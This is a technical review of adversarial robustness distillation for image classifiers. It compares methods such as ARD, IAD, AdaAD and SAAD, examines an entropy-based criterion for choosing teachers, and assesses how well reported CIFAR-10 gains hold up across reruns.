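If confidence on unlearnable images does the damage, a user could measure it before distilling anything. Lee and Chung call their rule the Unlearnable-Entropy Criterion, and it prefers the teacher with the highest entropy on those images. Training 60 networks to find the images would defeat the purpose, so they use a substitute set from a single network:

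1. Train one network of the student's architecture with ordinary adversarial training, and keep the weights from its robustness peak.
2. Collect the training images that it misclassifies under attack. These form the proxy set.
3. Attack each of these images with ten rounds of PGD against that network.
4. Give the attacked images to every candidate teacher and average the entropy of its answers.

The proxy set is larger than the strict one. All 60 networks fail on the same 5,217 images, while ten adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks share 8,360 failures, so each of those ten must fail on at least 8,360 images. LTD's entropy of 1.906 on the strict set is equivalent to spreading the probability evenly over about 6.7 classes, while Gowal's 0.198 is equivalent to about 1.2.

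Lee and Chung tested the rule on 19 public robust CIFAR-10 networks, with AutoAttack accuracies from 55.54% to 73.71%. The correlation between a teacher's entropy on the proxy set and its student's final robust accuracy was above 0.9, whether the proxy set came from an adversarially trained network or from one trained with TRADES. The usual criteria for choosing a teacher did far worse. Clean accuracy predicted the student's robustness poorly, and the teacher's own AutoAttack accuracy again had, if anything, a negative correlation with it. In a separate comparison of one low-entropy and one high-entropy teacher, the high-entropy teacher did better across five distillation methods.

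An overfitted student could lower the transferable share, but the entropy criterion avoids this problem because it relies on a reference network that never learns from any of the candidate teachers. The criterion also requires only one adversarial training run and one pass of the proxy set through each teacher.

The comparison doesn't include the teacher's average entropy over all training images. A teacher that is unsure about the hardest images is probably less sure in general, and if average entropy predicted the student's robustness equally well, the proxy set would be unnecessary. The measure also uses attacked images, as in the analysis behind SAAD, although ARD, the default method in these experiments, trains on the teacher's outputs for clean images.

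The criterion measures only whether a teacher is unsure on images the student cannot learn. In the theory, a good teacher must also be confident on the images the student can learn. A network that gave every class the same probability on every image would get the highest possible score and teach the student nothing. None of the 19 candidates was like this, because Lee and Chung included only networks more robust than the student could become through adversarial training or TRADES. Anyone applying the rule to other networks would need a similar filter, as well as a new proxy set for each student architecture, since a larger student can learn some of the images on which a smaller one needs an unsure teacher.

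## Do the teacher's mistakes harm the student?

In Lee and Chung's theory, the harmful teacher classifies every training image correctly, so a student can lose robustness without copying any mistakes. Mistakes might still do harm, and IAD and DGAD are based on the assumption that they do. But a mistake can only harm the student if it enters the student's loss, and in several methods it can't.

### Which methods let the mistakes in

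The teacher's errors on a student-crafted input x̃ matter only if the loss uses the teacher's output there.

| Method | What the student copies | How errors on x̃ enter the loss |
|---|---|---|
| ARD, RSLAD | T(x) | They don't |
| IAD-I | T(x) and S(x) | Only through the weight on S(x) |
| ARD or RSLAD with IGDM | T(x) and the change in the teacher's logits across the box | Through the change in logits |
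| AKD², AKD, AdaAD, SAAD | T(x̃) | Directly |
| IAD-II | T(x̃) and S(x) | Directly, at reduced weight |
| DGAD | T(x̃) after the swap | Directly, with the top class corrected |

Zhu and colleagues use ARD as an example of fully trusting the teacher, but they define adversarial distillation in general as minimising KL(S(x̃), T(x̃)), which describes part of AKD² and not ARD. ARD trains the student to match T(x), the teacher's output on the clean image, so the decline they found in the teacher's accuracy on student-crafted inputs does not affect ARD's targets. ARD does pass on the teacher's mistakes on clean images, but the number of these mistakes stays constant during training.

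Under AutoAttack, IAD-I has a median lead of about 0.5 points over ARD, and IAD-II has a median lead of about 0.4 points over AKD². AKD², unlike ARD, copies the teacher's errors, so IAD-II should gain more than IAD-I if the benefit came from protecting the student from those errors.

Methods that copy T(x̃) can also do well with a teacher that is often wrong. Lee and Chung used five methods to train students from the larger LTD network, which has 57.71% AutoAttack accuracy and is unsure about the images the student can't learn. The students trained with ARD, IAD and RSLAD, which use clean-input targets, scored between 48.66% and 49.86%. AdaAD's student scored 52.08%, even though AdaAD's search can find points where only the teacher is wrong. AdaAD also differs from the other methods in its search, so the teacher's mistakes may still lower its student's accuracy, but by less than the rest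 of the method raises it.

### What IAD's ablations isolate

IAD relies less on the teacher where the teacher performs badly, and it adds a consistency penalty on the student's own predictions, like the one in TRADES. Zhu and colleagues tested these two changes in ablations that use a ResNet-18 student on CIFAR-10 unless stated otherwise. Most of the ablations report accuracy under PGD-20 and C&W but not under AutoAttack.

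#### Down-weighting the teacher

In the most direct test of whether the robust teacher's wrong answers hurt the student, Zhu and colleagues started from AKD², reduced the weight of those answers, and left out the student's own term.

| Loss | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|
| AKD² | 83.52 | 51.36 | 50.36 |
| AKD² with wrong answers down-weighted | 83.37 | 51.49 | 50.40 |
| IAD-II, which adds the student's own term | 83.21 | 51.85 | 50.67 |

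Down-weighting the teacher's unreliable answers by itself raises robust accuracy by 0.13 points under PGD-20 and 0.04 under C&W, or 13 and 4 of the 10,000 test images. Differences this small could come from chance in training, though Zhu and colleagues conclude that fitting the unreliable answers "consistently" lowers robust accuracy. IAD-II gains 0.49 and 0.31 points over AKD² in total, so most of the improvement comes when the student's own term is added.

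Removing AKD²'s ordinary teacher had a larger effect than down-weighting the robust one, raising PGD-20 accuracy by 0.36 points to 51.72% and lowering clean accuracy by 0.86 points. The ordinary teacher also receives the adversarial input x̃ and has no adversarial training, but IAD-II leaves its weight unchanged.

In IAD-I, down-weighting the teacher makes the student less robust. The published method weights the student's own term by 1 − α and leaves the teacher's term at full weight. A variant multiplies the teacher's term by α. The table gives the variant's accuracy minus the published method's.

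| Dataset | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | +1.24 | −0.37 | −0.11 |
| CIFAR-100 | +0.35 | −0.08 | −0.20 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | +0.52 | −0.72 | −1.10 |

The largest loss is on Tiny-ImageNet, where the teacher is weakest and partial trust should help most. This fits the argument that IAD-I's target, T(x), may be right even when T(x̃) is wrong, so down-weighting it on those images discards useful guidance.

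#### Strengthening the student's own term

Zhu and colleagues also replaced the weight 1 − α with a constant, so the student's own term had the same weight on every image, regardless of how well the teacher did on it.

| Weight on the student's own term | IAD-I clean | IAD-I PGD-20 | IAD-I C&W | IAD-II clean | IAD-II PGD-20 | IAD-II C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − α | 82.09 | 52.14 | 50.74 | 83.21 | 51.85 | 50.67 |
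| 0.5 | 81.46 | 52.77 | 50.67 | 82.76 | 52.50 | 50.67 |
| 1 | 80.04 | 54.14 | 50.88 | 81.33 | 53.32 | 50.84 |
| 2 | 77.59 | 55.64 | 50.72 | 80.95 | 54.02 | 51.13 |
| 4 | 77.34 | 55.78 | 51.29 | 80.43 | 55.27 | 51.97 |

With a constant weight of 4, IAD-I gains 3.64 points under PGD-20 but only 0.55 under C&W, and loses 4.75 points of clean accuracy. The gap between its accuracy under the two attacks grows from 1.40 to 4.49 points, which suggests that much of the PGD-20 gain is not real robustness. A strong consistency penalty probably flattens the student's probabilities. PGD increases the cross-entropy by raising every wrong class's logit in proportion to its probability, so when the probabilities are flat, the attack is spread over many classes, while C&W concentrates on the closest rival.

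Changing the temperature moves PGD-20 accuracy just as easily. At a temperature of 0.1, plain ARD reached 55.81% and IAD-I 55.71%, compared with 51.36% and 52.14% at the usual temperature of 1. Zhu and colleagues give no AutoAttack or C&W figures for these runs, so it's unclear whether the lower temperature made either student more robust.

Another of their tables gives IAD-I a weight of 1 on the student's own term and α on the teacher's. These weights are probably swapped, because according to a footnote, the teacher's weight stays at 1. The printed weights also conflict with the results, since a constant weight of 1 on the student's own term gave 80.04% clean accuracy, well below the 82.09% listed for IAD-I.

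#### Changing how fast trust falls

The sweep over β, the exponent in α, includes AutoAttack accuracy. The second column gives α when the teacher's probability for the correct class is 0.1.

| β | α | IAD-I PGD-20 | IAD-I AutoAttack | IAD-II PGD-20 | IAD-II AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 51.49 | 48.26 | 51.59 | 48.39 |
| 0.05 | 0.89 | 51.51 | 48.73 | 52.23 | 48.75 |
| 0.1 | 0.79 | 51.75 | 48.53 | 52.07 | 48.36 |
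| 0.5 | 0.32 | 52.36 | 48.43 | 52.53 | 49.02 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 52.64 | 48.61 | 52.72 | 48.75 |

Robust accuracy under PGD-20 rises with β, apart from one small dip, but AutoAttack accuracy shows no clear trend, although Zhu and colleagues write that robust accuracy rises under all three strong attacks. IAD-II's AutoAttack accuracy is 48.75% both at β = 0.05, where a badly wrong teacher keeps 89% of its weight, and at β = 1, where it keeps 10%.

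### Selective trust or a consistency penalty?

The ablations suggest that the consistency penalty is the main source of IAD's gains. Down-weighting the teacher's wrong answers achieves almost nothing without it, and the gains under PGD-20 grow when the penalty applies equally to every image. Trusting the teacher less also does not steadily raise AutoAttack accuracy, although β = 1 comes close to the rule that Zhu and colleagues recommend.

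The variant of IAD-I that multiplies the teacher's term by α provides good evidence for IAD. Its two weights always sum to 1, so it only moves weight from the teacher to the student. On CIFAR-10 it beats ARD on clean images (83.33% against 83.13%), under PGD-20 (51.77% against 51.36%) and under C&W (50.63% against 50.37%). A uniform consistency penalty usually lowers clean accuracy, so the choice of images may matter. The advantage is less clear on other datasets, where the variant falls 0.77 points below ARD in clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 0.32 points below it under C&W on Tiny-ImageNet.

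The comparison with a constant weight of 0.5 also supports IAD. At β = 0.1, the weight 1 − α rarely exceeds 0.4, so its average must be far below 0.5. The selective weight still matches the constant one under C&W and keeps 0.63 points more clean accuracy in IAD-I. A small penalty on the right images may therefore work better than a larger one on every image.

A control could test this by computing the weights as usual at each training step, then shuffling them among the images in the batch. This would keep the average penalty the same but no longer concentrate it on the images where the teacher does badly. If the shuffled version did as well as IAD, the choice of images would not matter.

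### One image under both weighting rules

SAAD seems to contradict IAD because it gives more weight to images on which the student's attack also affects the teacher. Whether the two conflict on a given image depends on what "affects" means. Lee and Chung count the teacher as affected when its answer on x̃ is at least as close to its answer under its own attack as to its clean answer, whether or not its answer on x̃ is right.

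In the attacked cat example, the teacher's probabilities for cat, dog and ship are (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) on the clean image x and (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) on x̃. Suppose they are (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) on x̂, the input that an attack crafts against the teacher. Then KL(T(x), T(x̃)) is 0.41 and KL(T(x̂), T(x̃)) is 0.03, so the sample is transferable. The teacher also misclassifies it as a dog.

SAAD's weight is the teacher's entropy on x̃, which is 0.90 here. IAD's α is 0.89 at β = 0.1, so IAD hardly reduces the teacher's influence on this image either. At β = 1, α is 0.30 and the two rules differ clearly. The table also shows three other possible teacher outputs on x̃.

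| Teacher's answer on x̃ | Description | SAAD weight | IAD's α at β = 0.1 | IAD's α at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | right and confident | 0.11 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 0.52, 0.38, 0.10 | right but unsure | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.52 |
| 0.30, 0.60, 0.10 | wrong but unsure | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.30 |
| 0.01, 0.98, 0.01 | wrong and confident | 0.11 | 0.63 | 0.01 |

Both rules reduce the teacher's influence when it is confidently wrong. At the published β, they differ most on answers that are confident and right, which IAD treats as the most trustworthy and SAAD almost ignores.

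The weights also do different jobs. SAAD's weight sets how much an image counts in training, while α and 1 − α divide the guidance on that image between the teacher and the student. The formulas are compatible, so a single loss could use both:

H(T(x̃)) · [ α · KL(S(x̃), T(x̃)) + (1 − α) · KL(S(x̃), S(x)) ]

However, SAAD can let a teacher's mistake outweigh its correct answer. Suppose the student predicts (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) for each of two attacked cat images, and the teacher is wrong but unsure about the first and right and confident about the second, as in the table. Before weighting, the teacher's targets give gradients on the cat logit of +0.10 for the first image and −0.58 for the second. SAAD's weights change these to +0.09 and −0.06, so the push towards the wrong answer becomes the larger. Multiplying by IAD's α at β = 0.1 instead gives +0.09 and −0.58, so the push towards the right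 answer stays much larger.

This matters less than it might, because the two rules were designed for different teachers. Zhu and colleagues mostly used teachers with 47% to 52% AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10, which make many mistakes on adversarial inputs crafted against the student. SAAD's two CIFAR-10 teachers classified 98.73% and 99.39% of such training inputs correctly. With such teachers, α is close to 1 on nearly every image, so IAD-I is nearly the same as ARD. With the Gowal teacher, IAD's student scored 40.70% under AutoAttack and ARD's 40.79%.

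When the teacher is unsure, IAD's rule changes the training but doesn't help. With the larger LTD network as teacher, IAD scored 48.66% in Lee and Chung's comparison, 0.96 points below ARD. IAD also left a wider gap between the student's robust accuracy on training and test images, at 29.14 points compared with 22.26 for ARD. This may be because the student's own answers are more confident than the teacher's on hard images, so copying them brings back the pressure to memorise. The evidence is weak, though, because the two methods differed by only 0.11 points with the same teacher in the SAAD paper.

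### Separating mistakes from confidence

A teacher's answer can be right or wrong, and it can be confident or unsure. A fair experiment would vary one property and hold the other fixed. Swapping the probabilities of the correct class and the top class corrects a wrong answer but keeps its entropy, because entropy doesn't depend on which class has which probability. Dividing the teacher's logits by a temperature changes the entropy but keeps the top class. For the attacked cat, where the student's probabilities are (0.4, 0.5, 0.1), a temperature of one third gives the two confident targets below.

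| Target | Cat, dog, ship | Entropy | Gradient on the cat logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong and unsure (the teacher's answer) | 0.30, 0.60, 0.10 | 0.90 | +0.10 |
| Right and unsure | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.90 | −0.20 |
| Wrong and confident | 0.11, 0.89, 0.00 | 0.37 | +0.29 |
| Right and confident | 0.89, 0.11, 0.00 | 0.37 | −0.49 |

The experiment could run as follows:

1. Choose a teacher that often errs on student-crafted inputs, such as an adversarially trained ResNet-18.
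2. Attack the student alone, so that the teacher's altered answers don't affect the search directly, and use T(x̃) as the target.
3. Train one group of students on each kind of target. Apply the temperature only to the teacher, because a student can satisfy the loss at any temperature by matching the teacher's logits if both networks use the same one.
4. Repeat the test with a teacher that is nearly always right, and introduce mistakes by swapping its top two classes on a chosen share of images.
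5. Train several students per group and report AutoAttack accuracy at both the best and the last checkpoint.

If the teacher's mistakes harm the student, correcting the targets while keeping their entropy the same should make the student more robust. If the harm comes from the teacher's confidence, students trained on flatter targets should lose less robustness late in training, even when some of those targets are wrong. The target swaps should be tested separately on learnable and unlearnable images, because a confident target on an unlearnable image should push the student to memorise noise whichever class it favours, and correcting it might make no difference.

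Park and Min ran something close to half of this experiment in their ablation of DGAD, where a swap corrects the teacher without changing its entropy. When the teacher had 51.79% AutoAttack accuracy, swapping its wrong answers on adversarial inputs barely changed the student's AutoAttack accuracy. This suggests that the teacher's mistakes on x̃ have little effect on robustness, though they may reduce clean accuracy somewhat.

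The test may underestimate the harm, because AdaAD's search still uses the teacher's uncorrected answers. The search can pick a point where the student is right and the teacher is wrong. In the earlier two-class example, the student gave (0.7, 0.3) at such a point and the teacher gave (0.2, 0.8). The swap changes the target to (0.8, 0.2). This prevents a harmful update, but the student learns little from that input because it already nearly matches the target. An attack on the student alone would avoid this problem.

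Lee and Chung also added the swap to SAAD, with the Gowal teacher. AutoAttack accuracy fell from 50.35% to 50.07%, and they concluded that explicit correction offers limited practical benefit. But this teacher was wrong on only 0.61% of the student-crafted training inputs they tested, or about 300 of 50,000 images. Correcting so few answers could hardly change the student, so we can't infer much from this result about teachers that make many mistakes.

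Lee and Chung's experiment with the Rebuffi teacher comes closest to testing the effect of confidence. But adding the true label changes both accuracy and confidence, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of either. Flattening the teacher's answers while keeping its top class fixed would measure the effect of confidence directly.

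## How well the reported gains hold up

Until someone runs such an experiment, the case for each method rests mainly on the AutoAttack gains reported in its own paper. The best check on those gains is other researchers' reruns of the method as a baseline. Most later papers rerun ARD, so it is a convenient reference point.

### Gains over ARD in six papers

The table covers CIFAR-10. The ARD column gives AutoAttack accuracy in percent, and the columns to its right give each method's gain over ARD in percentage points. The number beside each teacher is that teacher's AutoAttack accuracy.

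| Results from | Teacher | Student | Checkpoint | ARD | IAD | RSLAD | AdaAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | ResNet-18, adversarial training, 46.70 | ResNet-18 | not stated | 48.05 | +0.61 | – | – |
| Zhu and colleagues | ResNet-18, TRADES, 49.47 | ResNet-18 | not stated | 49.92 | +0.25 | – | – |
| Zi and colleagues | WideResNet-34-10, TRADES, 53.08 | ResNet-18 | best | 49.19 | – | +2.30 | – |
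| Huang and colleagues | LTD WideResNet-34-20, 57.71 | ResNet-18 | best | 48.07 | +1.78 | +0.59 | +3.30 |
| Huang and colleagues | WideResNet-34-10, 51.79 | ResNet-18 | best | 48.62 | +0.20 | −0.17 | +1.44 |
| Huang and colleagues | ResNet-18, adversarial training, 47.69 | ResNet-18 | best | 46.61 | +1.59 | +2.45 | +3.00 |
| Huang and colleagues | LTD WideResNet-34-20, 57.71 | MobileNetV2 | best | 44.04 | +3.07 | +2.71 | +3.62 |
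| Huang and colleagues | WideResNet-34-10, 51.79 | MobileNetV2 | best | 46.48 | −0.82 | +0.70 | +1.49 |
| Lee and Chung, SAAD paper | LTD WideResNet-34-20, 57.71 | ResNet-18 | probably last | 48.78 | −0.11 | +1.80 | +3.65 |
| Lee and Chung, SAAD paper | Bartoldson WideResNet-94-16, 73.71 | ResNet-18 | probably last | 41.66 | +0.14 | +2.76 | +2.89 |
| Lee and Chung, SAAD paper | Gowal WideResNet-28-10, 63.38 | ResNet-18 | probably last | 40.79 | −0.09 | −0.22 | +2.48 |
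| Lee and Chung, SAAD paper | Bartoldson WideResNet-94-16, 73.71 | MobileNetV2 | probably last | 41.24 | +0.11 | +1.32 | +1.77 |
| Lee and Chung, SAAD paper | Gowal WideResNet-28-10, 63.38 | MobileNetV2 | probably last | 41.47 | +0.04 | +0.31 | +0.48 |
| Lee and Chung, ICML 2026 | Gowal WideResNet-70-16, 66.10 | ResNet-18 | last | 40.07 | +0.42 | −1.67 | +0.44 |
| Lee and Chung, ICML 2026 | LTD WideResNet-34-20, 57.71 | ResNet-18 | last | 49.62 | −0.96 | +0.24 | +2.46 |
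| Li and colleagues | WideResNet-34-10, 54.33 | ResNet-18 | not stated | 50.01 | +0.09 | +1.48 | +2.01 |
| Li and colleagues | WideResNet-34-10, 54.33 | MobileNetV2 | not stated | 48.67 | −0.61 | +1.61 | +1.28 |

IAD's gain is the least reliable of the three. In the fourteen reruns by other authors, IAD beat ARD nine times, with a median gain of 0.10 points. Some of these reruns were unlikely to show a gain, because IAD is almost the same as ARD when the teacher is nearly always right. But IAD also trailed ARD by more than half a point in three reruns with less confident or less accurate teachers.

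IAD's largest gains came where ARD did badly. With MobileNetV2 and the LTD teacher, ARD scored 44.04%, below the 44.56% that Huang and colleagues got from adversarial training without a teacher. In that setting, IAD beat ARD by 3.07 points but beat TRADES, the better of the two methods that use no teacher, by only 1.44.

The rerun closest to IAD's original setting used an adversarially trained ResNet-18 to teach another ResNet-18. IAD gained 1.59 points in that rerun, compared with the 0.61 that Zhu and colleagues reported. The baseline again explains much of the difference, since the ARD student finished 1.08 points below its teacher in the rerun but 1.35 points above its teacher in the original.

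AdaAD's gain holds up better. It was positive in all nine reruns by other authors, with a median of 2.01 points. RSLAD beat ARD in eleven of its fourteen reruns, with a median gain of 1.01 points, compared with 2.30 in its own paper.

Other methods have had fewer outside tests. AKD's gain over ARD ranged from −0.81 to +2.78 points in the five CIFAR-10 settings that Huang and colleagues tried. PeerAiD gained 0.24 points with ResNet-18 and 0.09 with MobileNetV2 when Li and colleagues reran it. Li and colleagues' own method, CGARD, gained 2.45 and 2.19 points in the same tests. SAAD gained 3.91 to 9.56 points in its own paper. These six papers include no results for CGARD or SAAD from other groups.

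### One teacher and one student in three papers

Three of the papers used the same public teacher, the LTD WideResNet-34-20, with a ResNet-18 student, so their results show how much a score can vary when only the training details and the checkpoint change.

ARD scored 48.07%, 48.78% and 49.62% in the three papers, RSLAD scored 48.66%, 50.58% and 49.86%, and AdaAD scored 51.37%, 52.43% and 52.08%. The same method's score differs by 1.06 to 1.92 points between papers, which is more than most of the gains over the previous best method. IAD ranked second of the four methods in one paper and last in another. AdaAD came first in all three, at least 2.46 points ahead of ARD, so its advantage with this teacher is well supported.

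Two of the three sets of results come from Lee and Chung, and even those differ. RSLAD led ARD by 1.80 points in their SAAD paper and by 0.24 points in their ICML 2026 paper.

In AdaAD's original results, the largest ResNet-18 gain and the highest accuracy, 54.23%, both came with a teacher from work on low-temperature distillation (LTD). Lee and Chung later used this network as their example of an unsure, effective teacher. Huang and colleagues concluded that AdaAD benefits from a more robust teacher, but the LTD network may have helped because its predictions are less confident. They didn't measure the entropy of either CIFAR-10 teacher, so their comparison can't separate the two explanations.

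AdaAD beats ARD by 0.44 to 2.89 points in the table when the teacher is overconfident, but its students still perform poorly. With the Bartoldson teacher, AdaAD's ResNet-18 reached 44.55%, while TRADES reached 46.46% with no teacher.

### Five methods under two teachers

Lee and Chung compared five distillation methods under two teachers to see whether the choice of teacher or the choice of loss matters more. The low-entropy teacher is the Gowal WideResNet-70-16, whose average entropy on the images the student cannot learn is 0.059. The high-entropy teacher is the LTD WideResNet-34-20, with an average of 1.882 on the same images. Here, IGDM means AdaAD with the slope-matching term.

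The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-18 students on CIFAR-10 after the last epoch. The train–test gap is robust accuracy on training images minus robust accuracy on test images, and the last column shows how far robust test accuracy fell from its peak.

| Teacher | Method | Clean | PGD-20 | AutoAttack | Train–test gap | Fall from peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low entropy | ARD | 84.26 | 41.51 | 40.07 | 53.38 | 8.04 |
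| Low entropy | IAD | 84.41 | 42.01 | 40.49 | 53.17 | 7.62 |
| Low entropy | RSLAD | 84.37 | 40.26 | 38.40 | 57.09 | 7.42 |
| Low entropy | AdaAD | 84.10 | 42.20 | 40.51 | 53.04 | 8.03 |
| Low entropy | IGDM | 84.50 | 46.33 | 43.91 | 49.32 | 5.06 |
| Low entropy | Average | 84.33 | 42.46 | 40.68 | 53.20 | 7.23 |
| High entropy | ARD | 85.26 | 54.14 | 49.62 | 22.26 | 0.40 |
| High entropy | IAD | 84.83 | 52.90 | 48.66 | 29.14 | 0.71 |
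| High entropy | RSLAD | 84.44 | 54.30 | 49.86 | 28.40 | 0.31 |
| High entropy | AdaAD | 85.69 | 56.41 | 52.08 | 30.56 | 0.50 |
| High entropy | IGDM | 85.26 | 57.09 | 52.73 | 30.28 | 0.71 |
| High entropy | Average | 85.10 | 54.97 | 50.59 | 28.13 | 0.53 |

The choice of teacher affected robustness more than the choice of loss. Switching to the high-entropy teacher raised AutoAttack accuracy by 8.17 to 11.57 points, depending on the method, although that teacher was 8.39 points less robust than the other. With the same teacher, the best and worst methods differed by at most 5.51 points. The worst method with the high-entropy teacher beat the best method with the other teacher by 4.75 points.

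But these teachers lie near opposite ends of the entropy range, and in one comparison of a less extreme pair, the loss mattered more than the teacher. When Huang and colleagues replaced their WideResNet-34-10 teacher with the LTD network, the accuracy of their ResNet-18 students rose by only 0.85 points on average across six distillation methods. The methods differed by 2.37 points under one teacher and 4.89 under the other. Avoiding an overconfident teacher is therefore the most important choice, and after that the loss can matter as much as which reasonable teacher one picks.

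### The best checkpoint and the last

The teacher's effect also depends on when training stops. Each student's peak accuracy can be estimated by adding its drop from the peak to its final PGD-20 accuracy, assuming the drop was measured with the same attack. By this estimate, the two teachers' students differ by an average of 5.81 points at their peaks and 12.51 points at the end of training. More than half of the final gap therefore comes from robust overfitting, which early stopping would largely avoid.

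IGDM's lead over AdaAD shrinks in the same way. With the low-entropy teacher, it is 4.13 points under PGD-20 at the last epoch but about 1.16 at the peak. AdaAD's lead over ARD is about 0.7 points in both cases.

Scores for plain adversarial training show how much such choices can distort comparisons between papers. A ResNet-18 trained this way on CIFAR-10 scored 48.04% under AutoAttack in the tests by Li and colleagues, 47.69% in those by Huang and colleagues and 40.85% in Lee and Chung's SAAD paper. The lowest score probably comes from the last-epoch checkpoint. The same distilled model would show a gain 7.19 points larger over the lowest baseline than over the highest, so a reported gain over adversarial training means little unless the paper states how it chose its checkpoints.

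Huang and colleagues don't mention using separate validation images to choose their best checkpoint, so their scores may be slightly too high for every method. It would be fairer to choose the checkpoint using held-out training images, then report AutoAttack accuracy for both that checkpoint and the last one.

### How large a gain chance could produce

The choice of test images adds random error to these results. Suppose that, under attack, exactly one of two students is right on 1,000 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The standard error of the difference between their accuracies is then about √1000/10,000, or 0.32 percentage points. Two equally robust students could therefore appear 0.6 points apart by chance, which is the size of IAD's larger gain in its own ResNet-18 tests on CIFAR-10.

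The assumed disagreement is realistic. Lee and Chung found that the best and last checkpoints of adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks disagreed on 13.5% of test images under PGD-20, even though they came from the same run.

The other kind is the randomness of training, which starts from random weights and uses the images in random order. SAAD's standard deviation over three runs was at most 0.23 points. If a rival method also had a standard deviation of 0.23 points, the difference between one run of each would have a standard deviation of about 0.33 points. Zhu and colleagues, Huang and colleagues and Li and colleagues give no spread over repeated runs in their main results, and neither does the comparison of five methods under two teachers.

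Even within one paper, repeated figures differ. Lee and Chung list the AutoAttack accuracy of RSLAD with the Bartoldson teacher as 44.07% in one table and 44.42% in another. With the Gowal teacher, the corresponding figures are 41.08% and 40.57%.

A gain of a quarter of a point is weak evidence by itself, but IAD-I beat ARD in all ten settings in its original paper, so it probably helps a little under that paper's recipe. However, the reruns suggest that the benefit does not carry over reliably to other recipes and teachers.

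### Which attack produces the score

On CIFAR-10, IAD-I's gains over ARD are larger under PGD-20 than under AutoAttack in all four settings that Zhu and colleagues tested. With WideResNet-34-10 and an adversarially trained teacher, for instance, the gain is 1.01 points under PGD-20 and 0.54 under AutoAttack. In AdaAD's own ResNet-18 tests, its gains over ARD are nearly the same under both attacks with the two WideResNet teachers. They are 3.29 points under PGD and 3.30 under AutoAttack with the LTD teacher, and 1.46 and 1.44 with the other. With the ResNet-18 teacher, the gain is larger under AutoAttack, at 3.00 points against 2.40 under PGD.

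Sometimes the attack changes which method wins. In tests by Huang and colleagues with the WideResNet-34-10 teacher, AKD's ResNet-18 student led ARD's by 0.61 points under PGD but trailed it by 0.25 under AutoAttack. In Lee and Chung's SAAD paper, IGDM kept its lead over AdaAD with the Gowal WideResNet-28-10 teacher, but the lead fell from 3.93 points under PGD to 1.49 under AutoAttack.

Scores under attacks with the same name are not always comparable either. Huang and colleagues ran the C&W attack with a limit on the total squared change to the image, and their students kept 72% to 81% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Most other papers here limit the change to each colour value separately, and their students score around 50% under C&W.

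Attacks transferred from another network are weaker and separate the methods less clearly. When Huang and colleagues attacked their students with PGD inputs made against a ResNet-34, IAD's student kept 65.57% accuracy and AdaAD's kept 64.57%, although AdaAD's student did better under AutoAttack. Li and colleagues found that CGARD beat AdaAD in three transferred PGD tests, but by only 0.01 to 0.14 percentage points, or 1 to 14 images.

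### Unequal training and tuning

Authors usually tune their own method and run the others with published settings, which may suit a different teacher or training schedule. For example, Lee and Chung kept each method's original settings, so IAD ran with values its authors had chosen while distilling between networks of equal size.

The choice of temperature can weaken a baseline. Zhu and colleagues ran ARD at a temperature of 1. Huang and colleagues, in the AdaAD paper, used the temperature recommended in each method's own paper, which is 30 for ARD on CIFAR-10. When Zhu and colleagues raised ARD's temperature from 1 to 20, its PGD-20 accuracy fell from 51.36% to 50.44%, so the higher temperature in the AdaAD paper may explain part of ARD's weak results there.

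Other training settings differ too. Weight decay was 0.0005 in the runs by Huang and colleagues and 0.0002 in the other reruns that state it. Li and colleagues trained CGARD for 300 epochs but describe the baselines only as their own reproductions, so it is unclear whether the baselines trained for as long. This matters because training ARD for longer narrowed RSLAD's original lead.

### Small images and similar networks

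All six papers use 32-by-32-pixel images, and two of the groups add Tiny-ImageNet, whose images are 64 by 64. None tests the methods on full-size photographs. The students are ResNets, WideResNets or MobileNetV2, and the 19 teachers in Lee and Chung's ICML 2026 paper are all ResNets or WideResNets. These are all convolutional networks, so the results may not hold for vision transformers, a newer type of image classifier.

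The size of the gain depends on the student, even within this narrow group. With the Gowal WideResNet-28-10 teacher, AdaAD gained 2.48 points over ARD on ResNet-18 but 0.48 on MobileNetV2. Across CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, a gain on one student or dataset is often smaller on another.

Distillation papers also test a narrow range of attacks, mostly reporting results for changes limited per colour value, although RobustBench has a separate list for changes limited in total size. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) questions whether the most commonly reported of these tests, AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, is a suitable benchmark.

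Lee and Chung also attacked students of the Gowal WideResNet-28-10 teacher on altered versions of the CIFAR-10 test data, including noisy and blurred ones. Robust accuracy fell by about 15 points for both methods, from 40.79% to 25.87% for ARD and from 50.35% to 35.36% for SAAD. SAAD's lead was almost unchanged, so its gain does not depend on the exact original test images.

### AdaAD's 54.23% on RobustBench

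Huang and colleagues compared AdaAD's 54.23% only with ResNet-18 networks trained without additional data augmentation, the best of which had 52.48%. Lee and Chung's list of teachers from RobustBench includes two networks of about the same size with higher scores, a PreActResNet-18 at 58.50% and a ResNet-18 at 55.54%. Both learned from artificially generated images as well as CIFAR-10. Both also come from papers older than AdaAD, so AdaAD's student was probably never the most robust ResNet-18 overall.

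The ranking has changed since 2023. Lee and Chung's SAAD paper, which uses the ranking as of February 2026, lists the Bartoldson WideResNet-94-16 as the strongest network, at 73.71%. It is unclear whether 54.23% would still lead among ResNet-18 networks trained without extra data, because Lee and Chung were choosing teachers, not listing every small network. A strict version of that category would also have to consider the teacher's training data, since a student can learn indirectly from images used only to train its teacher.

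The reruns do not test AdaAD's reported 54.23% either. That result used a search radius of 32/255 in training, while the reruns in the ICML 2026 paper used 8/255 and got 52.08% with the same teacher. The best ResNet-18 results for IGDM, SAAD and CGARD in these papers lie between 52.46% and 52.73%, all below 54.23%. If the larger radius works as reported, it helps more than most later changes to the loss, so it deserves an independent test.

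### Who has tested the findings on confidence

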